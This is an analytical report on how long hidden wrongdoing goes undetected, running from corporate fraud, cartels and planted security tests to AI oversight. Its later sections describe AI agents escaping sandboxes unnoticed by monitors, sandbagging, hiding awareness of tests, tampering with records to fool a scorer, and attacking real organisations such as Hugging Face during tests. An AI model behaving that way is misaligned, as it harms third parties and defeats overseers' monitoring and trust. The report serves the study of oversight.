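The 2009 study also shows why so much might stay hidden. It used about 800 news articles per case to trace who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, short sellers 14.5 per cent, the media 13 per cent, industry regulators such as health or energy agencies 13 per cent, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The SEC exposed only 7 per cent. In a 2010 summary of the study, the same economists stress that no single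 group accounted for more than a fifth of the cases.

These shares depend on judgements about who revealed each fraud first. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. The figures may understate employees' role, because employees could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. Short sellers rarely announce themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud came out.

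The people best placed to see a fraud often suffer for reporting it. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came to light another way. Of the employees who reported a fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

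Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government claim 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the study by Dyck and colleagues received $46.7 million on average. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent in all others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, but they could not determine whether rewards increased the total number of frauds caught or only the share that employees were first to report.

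### Warnings that regulators did not follow up

A fraud can also stay hidden after someone has reported it. In December 2008, the fund manager Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC had received six complaints about his business since 1992, according to JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009). In one of the complaints, made in 2005, the independent fraud investigator Harry Markopolos questioned whether the fund's returns were believable.

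The SEC's inspector general concluded that the complaints about Madoff's firm gave the agency "more than ample information" to justify a thorough examination, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009). SEC staff looked at the firm but never took the basic steps to find out whether it was a Ponzi scheme. The inspector general believed they could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992.

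As with Ames, Hanssen and Montes, the detection lag depends on whether the first warning counts as detection. The first complaint came more than 16 years before the confession. But if the SEC did not understand or believe the complaints, it had not yet noticed the fraud, and the detection was passive even though outsiders had been pointing to the fraud for years. Another complaint would probably have achieved little, because the SEC already had enough information but did not follow it up properly.

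In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported allegations of false accounting at Wirecard, a German payments company. The financial regulator, BaFin, responded in part by temporarily banning new bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The fraud became undeniable only in June 2020. Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard’s financial reporting* puts the missing cash at €1.9 billion. Short sellers and journalists together exposed more than a quarter of the American frauds in the 2009 study, so a regulator that acts against them gives up two of its better sources of information.

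Wirecard's supervisors also found it hard to share what they knew. BaFin divided the work of checking companies' accounts with a separate body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed how both had handled Wirecard since 2015. According to EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020), it found that strict secrecy rules may have kept the two bodies from exchanging relevant information, and that teams inside BaFin coordinated poorly. When several offices each hold part of the evidence, each may have too little to recognise a fraud, even if the combined evidence would be convincing.

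### What convicted cartels can show

Economists have mostly had to study cartels through the start and end dates of those that authorities convicted. For example, under the constant-rate model, an average duration of 5.8 years implies that about 17 per cent of cartels end each year.

Bryant and Eckard applied a model of this kind to 184 American cartels from 1961 to 1988 and estimated the yearly chance of indictment at no more than 13 to 17 per cent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same approach to all the cartels the European Commission had convicted since 1969 and estimated 12.9 to 13.3 per cent. The close agreement reflects how long convicted cartels lasted on the two continents more than how successful the authorities were at finding cartels.

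Both estimates apply only to cartels that were eventually caught, as Combe and colleagues state, and the others could be much harder to detect. The estimates also include cartels that fell apart for other reasons before they were discovered, so they give only an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery and can't be used to work out what share of cartels is never caught.

Overlooking these limits has practical consequences. Harrington and Wei describe an article that cites the American estimate as proof that "only about 13–17% of cartels in the US are detected", treating a yearly rate as a share of all cartels. In 2014 a group of economists and professors told an American appeals court that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected, citing both duration studies. Another study assumed a 15 per cent yearly chance of punishment and concluded that the best fine would be about a quarter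 lower than under the European Commission's formula. If the true chance is lower, fines would have to be higher to deter the same cartels.

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they fail to catch, and Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, adapted their method to cartels. A biologist might mark 100 fish and put them back in a lake. If ten of the 50 fish in a later catch are marked, that catch took a tenth of the marked fish and presumably a tenth of all the others, so the lake holds about 500.

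Ormosi treated investigations by the European Commission as catches. The data covered 492 firms between 1984 and 2005, and 94 of them had offended more than once. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1996, the method counts the firm as having escaped in each year in between. The estimated yearly chance of being caught was below 20 per cent in all but three years, and often below 10 per cent.

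This method also leaves out firms that were never caught. Ormosi argues that these firms are at least as hard to catch as the others, so the estimate is an upper bound for all cartels. However, the method counts a firm that behaved honestly from 1991 to 1995 as having escaped detection in those years, which makes the authorities look less effective against active cartels than they were. This error lowers the estimate, while leaving out uncaught firms raises it, so the upper bound is less secure than it seems.

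Ormosi also writes in the summary that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered", but the estimates are of the chance of detection in a given year. From the second year after a conviction, about 12 per cent of the firms left the pool of catchable offenders each year, for example because they stopped colluding. If the remaining firms had a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year, about half would eventually be caught again.

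Legal cartels offer some evidence of how often cartels collapse on their own. Cartels were legal in Finland for decades after the Second World War, and members had to register them. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) estimates that Finnish cartels tended to persist once formed, and that almost all manufacturing industries had one by 1990. If illegal cartels were equally durable, most of those that end would end because they were discovered, and authorities would catch the majority. But members of a legal cartel can meet openly and check that nobody is cheating on the agreed price, so illegal cartels probably break up more often, though no one knows how much more.

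Davies and Ormosi estimate the harm that cartels do instead of counting cartels. On assumptions they consider cautious, they calculate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels would account for at most a third of the harm. This matches the detection likelihood for corporate fraud, but the match does not confirm either figure. The cartel estimate comes from simulations and depends on assumptions about how undetected cartels differ from detected ones, whereas the Andersen experiment used an outside event that exposed hidden cases.

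## Tests in which the truth is known: planted violations and hidden flaws

Planted violations measure the likelihood of detection directly, because a tester who carries fake weapons past a guard can count every one the guard missed. Economists have no such count of the cartels that escaped detection. In American tests, guards at airports and public buildings missed between half and all of the planted items, and a federal agency failed to notice a team of intruders for five months. Researchers now test the oversight of AI systems in the same way, but good results are hard to trust because AI models often suspect they are being tested.

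### Why planting violations removes caught-cases bias

Recorded lags can be the same whether overseers catch 80 per cent of operations or 20 per cent. Overseers can tell these cases apart by secretly planting 100 harmless operations and seeing whether their staff find about 80 of them or about 20.

The tester also knows when each violation began, which investigators of real intrusions often have to guess from the surviving logs. If a planted violation is still undetected when a 60-day test ends, the tester can record its detection time as "longer than 60 days", so the data still include it.

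Auditors can also use planted violations to estimate the number of real ones, much as biologists use marked fish to estimate the number in a lake. Suppose a bank plants 50 false invoices, and its auditors find 20 of them along with 12 real frauds. If real frauds are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors caught 40 per cent of them too, so there were 30 in all and 18 remain hidden. If real frauds are half as easy to find, the auditors caught only 20 per cent, so there were 60 and 48 remain hidden. The test measures the detection rate for planted invoices exactly, but applying that rate to real frauds requires an assumption about how similar the two are.

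### Guards at airports and public buildings

In 2015 ABC News reported the results of tests in which government staff posed as airline passengers. *Growing chorus calls for federalizing building security* (Government Executive, 2010) covers early tests of the guards at federal buildings. Later figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) covers federal buildings, and *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (Government Executive, 2026) describes GAO's tests at veterans' medical facilities.

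| Place and time | What the testers did | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings, from July 2009 | Brought in prohibited items, such as fake guns and knives | More than 66% of 53 tests |
| Airports, reported in 2015 | Took mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints | 67 of 70 tests |
| Federal buildings, 2020–2023 | Brought in prohibited items | About half of nearly 500 tests |
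| Federal buildings, reported in 2025 | Brought in a baton, pepper spray or a tool with a knife | 13 of 27 tests |
| Veterans' facilities, 2025 | Brought in a tool with a prohibited knife | 30 of 30 tests |
| Veterans' facilities, 2025 | Drank what looked like alcohol in a waiting room | 25 of 26 tests |
| Veterans' facilities, 2025 | Entered offices, treatment rooms and other closed areas | 8 of 16 facilities |

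The veterans' facilities would have recorded none of the 30 knives, so their own records would have suggested that nobody was bringing any in. If each visit had carried even a one in ten chance of discovery, the probability of 30 misses in a row would have been only about 4 per cent.

The testers used different items, so the federal building results do not prove that guards improved after 2009. A baton may be easier or harder to spot than a fake gun. The samples are also small. Guards found the item in 14 of GAO's 27 tests, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about a third to about 70 per cent. That range assumes that GAO picked buildings at random, but GAO says its samples of 14 federal buildings and 30 veterans' facilities do not support general conclusions.

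According to GAO, the tests at the veterans' facilities targeted weaknesses that the Department of Veterans Affairs had already identified in its own risk assessments. Guards would probably have done better against violations chosen at random. But a capable intruder also looks for weak points, so tests that target them may better indicate how long such an intruder would go undetected.

In at least two tests, guards missed the item even though an alarm had gone off. Only two of the 30 veterans' facilities had metal detectors. One was not in use, and officers did not respond when the other went off. At an airport, an undercover agent set off an alarm, and the screener who then searched him missed a fake explosive taped to his back. As with the early reports about Ames and Madoff, these warnings failed because nobody followed them up properly.

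The airport figure is less certain than the others because it comes from unnamed officials briefed on the results. Roth (2015), then Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his office's latest airport tests met government auditing standards but that the results were secret. Secrecy hides the weaknesses from attackers but also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the tests were.

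Checkpoint tests measure the chance of discovery per attempt, but the time to discovery also depends on how often the violator tries. If each attempt at a federal building has an independent 52 per cent chance of discovery, only about one person in 20 gets through four times. At the airports' rate of 4 per cent, the cumulative chance of discovery reaches one half after about 16 attempts. But attempts are not independent if the weakness is permanent, as when a hospital has no metal detector and may miss the same knife every day for years.

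### Five months inside a federal agency

A longer test can measure how long detection takes. In early 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA sent a red team into the networks of a civilian federal agency without warning its defenders. The team imitated hackers working for a foreign state, partly to measure how long such hackers could stay.

The team gained access to sensitive servers, including some of the agency's most valuable systems. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke into a partner organisation and from there reached a second one. After five months, CISA told the agency's security centre about the intrusion and learned that the centre had not noticed it.

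The agency's detection lag was therefore more than five months, and nobody knows how much longer it would have been. This is consistent with Mandiant's records. If intrusions were detected at a constant rate, with the espionage median of 122 days, about 43 per cent would still be hidden after five months. But even one test is evidence against very fast detection. If the agency's median lag against such a team had been less than five weeks, the team would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden that long.

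The test is weak evidence about other federal agencies, which may have better or worse defences. But it shows how much a skilled intruder can do before being detected, since CISA's team had about 20 times as long as Mandiant's red teams usually need to reach their objectives.

### Certain audits in Indonesia

ACFE's survey comparison of surprise audits could not separate the effect of audits from that of good management. Olken (2007) solved this problem in *Monitoring Corruption* with a randomised trial of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages faced the usual 4 per cent chance of a government audit, while others learned in advance that an audit was certain.

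Engineers measured theft by taking samples from the finished roads, estimating what the roads had cost, and comparing this with the villages' reported spending. The trial could therefore count theft that no auditor had discovered. Making an audit certain reduced the share of missing money by eight percentage points.

The trial shows that audits can deter theft, but it does not measure how quickly they find it. The effect also depended on the villages knowing about the audits. That knowledge helps prevent theft, but it makes it harder to learn how people behave when nobody checks, which is also a problem in tests of AI models.

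### Planted misbehaviour in AI systems

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. To find out how much a monitor misses, researchers can ask a model to do something forbidden and see whether the monitor flags it.

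*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports on one such experiment by AISI. Researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. The figure was below 15 per cent for models AISI had tested before, and 32 per cent for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name.

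Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, and the 45 per cent figure leaves these out. With refusals included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of runs. The higher figure is more useful to an overseer worried about a model that has already decided to break the rules, because such a model would not refuse. The monitor did much better against attempts that required the most complex actions, and caught almost all of them.

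These results assume that the model performed as well as it could. Human red teams try to succeed because their job is to find weaknesses, but a model might perform below its ability, which would make the monitor look better than it is. The experiment also used a simulated sandbox with weak protection and a monitor that could not read the model's reasoning, so the escape rates do not apply to real systems with stronger defences.

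Planted cases are a fair test only if they come from outside the detection process. AISI built another monitor to find models that cheat in its tests, and estimated how often it missed cheating by running it on examples people had identified by hand. Those examples left out any cheating too subtle for people to notice, so the estimate also has a caught-cases bias. AISI treats the monitor's results as a lower bound on the amount of cheating.

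### Auditing games

Some flaws lie in the model itself and may not show in any single action. To test whether auditors can find them, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a flaw and another team tries to discover it. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can tell when the auditors have missed it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used this design to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

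False alarms matter more outside the game, because flawed models are probably rarer there. Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of flawed models and 10 per cent of sound ones. If half the models in a game are flawed, nine in ten flagged models have a flaw. If only one model in 100 is flawed, just one in 12 flagged models has a flaw. Auditors who have learned to expect false alarms may then dismiss a correct warning.

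Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Auditors in a game know there may be a flaw, so they keep looking after their first attempts fail, while auditors of an ordinary model may stop once the standard tests find nothing. A flaw that researchers add with brief special training may also be simpler and leave a more distinctive trace than one that develops throughout a model's training.

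Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers can train a model to deny its flaw and to behave well under every test they expect the auditors to use. Many natural flaws arise without any training to conceal them. A model that schemes on its own could be an exception, since it would have a reason to hide its scheming and might be better at hiding it than the researchers who design the auditing games.

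Comparing planted flaws with natural ones cannot fully settle which effect is stronger, because researchers can use only natural flaws that someone has found, and these may be easier to find than the rest. They could reduce this problem by using natural flaws found by chance, such as through a user's complaint, and checking whether the usual audits would have found them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. One is the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". This reason is strong only if misalignment that researchers produce on purpose is representative of misalignment that arises by accident.

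### Models that suspect a test

AI models often suspect that they are being tested, unlike the guards at veterans' hospitals, who did not know that the visitor with the knife was a tester. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

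The model could consider that a case might be a test without believing that it was, so the 96 per cent figure does not mean that it treated nearly every case as a test. Other measurements come closer to showing what a model believes. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Testers who relied on what the model wrote would therefore have missed most of the cases in which it recognised a test.

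The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic tries to measure silent awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews the record of each test. A judge then scores the record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

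Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its August 2026 risk report on earlier models also lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far off the test results might be.

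Experiments on other models suggest that awareness of being tested can make test results look too reassuring. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, to counter this awareness whether or not a model writes it down.

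The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test during real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 tasks it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations, testers will see misbehaviour about once in 25,000 runs, and will need about 75,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. If it suspects a test in half of its real tasks, it will misbehave in one in 2,000 of them, more than 12 times the rate seen in testing. If it suspects a test just as often in real work as in evaluations, the rate in testing will match the rate in real work.

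Suspicion could therefore even make a model behave better, as the certainty of an audit did for the Indonesian villages, provided that the model cannot tell real work from a test. Models that can tell the difference are the danger. To find out whether a model can, testers would need to measure how often it suspects a test during real use as well as during tests.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test in July 2026. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

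The model's stated belief that nobody would be hurt was therefore a poor excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may be trustworthy or may be waiting to misbehave on a task it believes is real.

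## Case reports: how long AI systems' unauthorised actions went unnoticed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In the three cases with usable dates, overseers noticed the first unauthorised acts after about three days, about seven weeks, and three to four months. The models made little effort to hide from the people running the tests, so these delays mostly reflect a lack of monitoring. A model that tried to stay hidden could take longer to detect.

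### The incidents disclosed in 2026

Most of the dates come from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI's are in a technical report on its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's are in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and AISI's are in its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also described a separate case at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

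| Models and victims | First known unauthorised act | First detection | How it came to light | Developer's or tester's disclosure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models; Hugging Face and others | 8 May | About 26 May by one team; 27 June by security staff | Staff saw it; later a security alert | 21 July | Why an agent wrote an unexpected file on 20 April |
| Anthropic's models; three organisations | April | 23 July | Search of old test records | 30 July | The exact date of each breach |
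| Models tested by AISI; software developers and others | 25 July | 28 July | Security alert about network traffic | 4 August | When the agents understood that their targets were real |
| OpenAI's models tested by Irregular; one website | Not disclosed | 29 July or earlier | Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August | When the attack happened and how Irregular found it |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios gives no dates, so the case cannot be used to estimate how long the hacking went unnoticed.

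### Did OpenAI miss the signs for weeks or for months?

The OpenAI case began during training. The agents could use an internal server that supplied software packages, but for many tasks they had no permission to use the internet or to communicate with one another. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on online files tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began using the server as a message board.

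Around 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the server, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. The next day, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet. On 11 July these agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service.

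Agents began passing notes two months before the breach. OpenAI staff first saw the notes two weeks later, which left more than six weeks in which the company could have acted. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had passed notes for months before the breach, while Axios reported warning signs weeks before it. Both are right, because they describe different intervals.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
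| First known attempt to break out, 8 May | A team sees the message board, about 26 May | 18 days |
| First known attempt to break out, 8 May | Security staff identify the message board, 27 June | 50 days |
| First known attempt to break out, 8 May | The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, 19 July | 72 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, 13 July | 2 days |
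| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |

The staff on call on 27 June were clearly responsible for stopping such activity, so the detection lag was at most 50 days. It was 18 days if the team that saw the message board in May also had the authority to intervene.

The remaining delay came after detection. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board on 5 July, although their on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published on the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

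OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read the reasoning that its models write during tests. It estimates that these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But staff had already received warnings 14 days and about 46 days before the breach, so another would have helped only if someone had responded to it differently.

### How OpenAI learned of the breach

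Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's own timeline, in which the first recovered action dates from 9 July and the agents entered production on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

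OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert revealed that agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the Hugging Face breach directly. The alert concerned activity that played no part in the attack, and it might never have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack eventually, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

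The events of 19 July also show how much agents can do between detection and containment. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account shortly before 01:00 on 20 July.

At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. A response five and a half hours after the first command would have come more than two fifths of the way through that period.

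### Anthropic searched its old records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious records on the first day and had identified all three breaches by the second day.

The earliest breach took place in April, so it went undetected for between 84 and 113 days. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records throughout. Once the company had a reason to search, it needed only two days, so nobody was looking during nearly all of the time before detection.

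The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. One had lost credentials, and the model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Without Anthropic's search, these breaches might have gone undetected.

In another case, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only through the July review. Before the package was removed, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The harm began within about an hour, so even a daily review of test records would have come too late.

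### The cases at AISI and Irregular

AISI's case had the shortest lag before detection. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

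The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but failed because a human maintainer rejected it.

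Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during a test. The test used an invented target whose name happened to match a real web address, and a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier. Irregular may therefore have found OpenAI's case by checking for the same error, although OpenAI does not say so.

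### How soon victims and the public heard

Disclosure was much faster than detection in Anthropic's case. The company told Irregular and tried to contact the victims four days after its first discovery, and told the public three days later. It had still not reached one of the victims when it published.

AISI told OpenAI about its models' part in the incident six days after the alert. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) dates AISI's public account to 4 August. The disclosure lag was seven days, longer than the detection lag.

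How long OpenAI took to disclose again depends on which detection is counted. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the next day. But by then 24 days had passed since its security staff identified the message board, and about eight weeks since the first team saw it. The company published its full account of the missed warnings on 26 August.

That account also describes earlier misuse of Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent searched for a file there using a stranger's access token, which works like a password and had been exposed online. On 26 May agents used several such tokens to create and change material on the site. OpenAI does not say when it discovered this misuse, and has found no evidence linking it to the July attack.

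### Hidden or merely unwatched?

Most of this activity would not have been hard to see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

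The agents did try to conceal their method, but from the program that scored their test. They had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended. They concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would read their records and reject such answers. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the records, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the records for this, so the effort was pointless.

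At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked results, all small and obvious tests of the method, though METR warns it could have missed better fakes. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The two may have meant different logs, or OpenAI may have disregarded trial runs. The disagreement matters because a search of old records, like Anthropic's, works only if the records are genuine.

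The agents seldom tried to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example of the worst behaviour the investigators found, a malicious software change with a misleading description. The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, where a monitor could have read them.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. OpenAI describes several of these refusals, but no case in which an agent alerted the company's staff. In Grimes's model, a secret shared by many people comes out because one of them tells an outsider. Secrets shared by AI agents may not come out this way unless developers train the agents to report what they see.

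AISI's case involved more deliberate deception. The agent created false identities to pressure the software maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. But this deception targeted outsiders, and AISI does not report any attempt to mislead its own staff. The agent triggered the alert by using the traffic-disguising network to get around a website's restrictions. Evasion can therefore make an agent easier to detect, although a more careful agent might have avoided this alert.

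Anthropic found no sign of hiding in its cases. Its models worked on the task they had been given, and nobody was watching.

### The developers' explanation and the critics' reply

Anthropic attributes its cases mainly to a misconfigured test. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, but the models had been told there was none, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

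This explains the models' first steps better than what they did next. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the same model often gave invalid reasons of this kind in repeats of the AISI test. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in.

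OpenAI describes its case as an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. The test contained tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The company had also switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

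The behaviour had also appeared in training, but OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the attack. The records showed that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that some had been rewarded for it. Training may therefore have taught the model to break out.

Critics have focused on OpenAI's oversight. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour, and its monitoring and governance had significant gaps. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

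The critics have the stronger case on timing. A configuration error can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why nobody noticed for three months. The companies concede much of this. Anthropic says that live monitoring and a more thorough review of records would have helped. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but did not run them on these tests, so the models with the fewest safeguards were under less scrutiny than those doing routine programming.

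Developers have had more success in spotting misuse by their customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had itself detected an espionage campaign in which human operators used Claude to attack other organisations. This is evidence that a developer can detect attacks carried out through its models, but we cannot tell from it how many such campaigns go unnoticed. Anthropic's usual misuse monitoring was not in place during the tests in which its models breached three organisations.

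### How far to trust the dates

The organisations that ran the tests supplied most of the dates, and each has an interest in appearing alert. Independent evidence covers only part of the OpenAI case. Hugging Face's timeline supports the dates of the attack itself. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all the records they studied dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI chose the period and could remove non-public information from their report. Because there were so many records, the investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

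METR did not check OpenAI's account of May and June, so OpenAI is the only source for the warnings that staff overlooked. That part of the account is unflattering, which makes it more credible, but the account may omit other warnings. The start date is also provisional. OpenAI describes the file of 20 April only as the earliest confirmed one on that server in 2026. If that file was part of the same activity, the lag until 27 June was 68 days instead of 50.

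Three cases with known dates are too few for a meaningful median. The most serious acts in all three came during tests in which developers or testers had told models to hack something. Only OpenAI's case began with ordinary work, in training tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a model in everyday use could misbehave unnoticed while writing software or managing someone's accounts.

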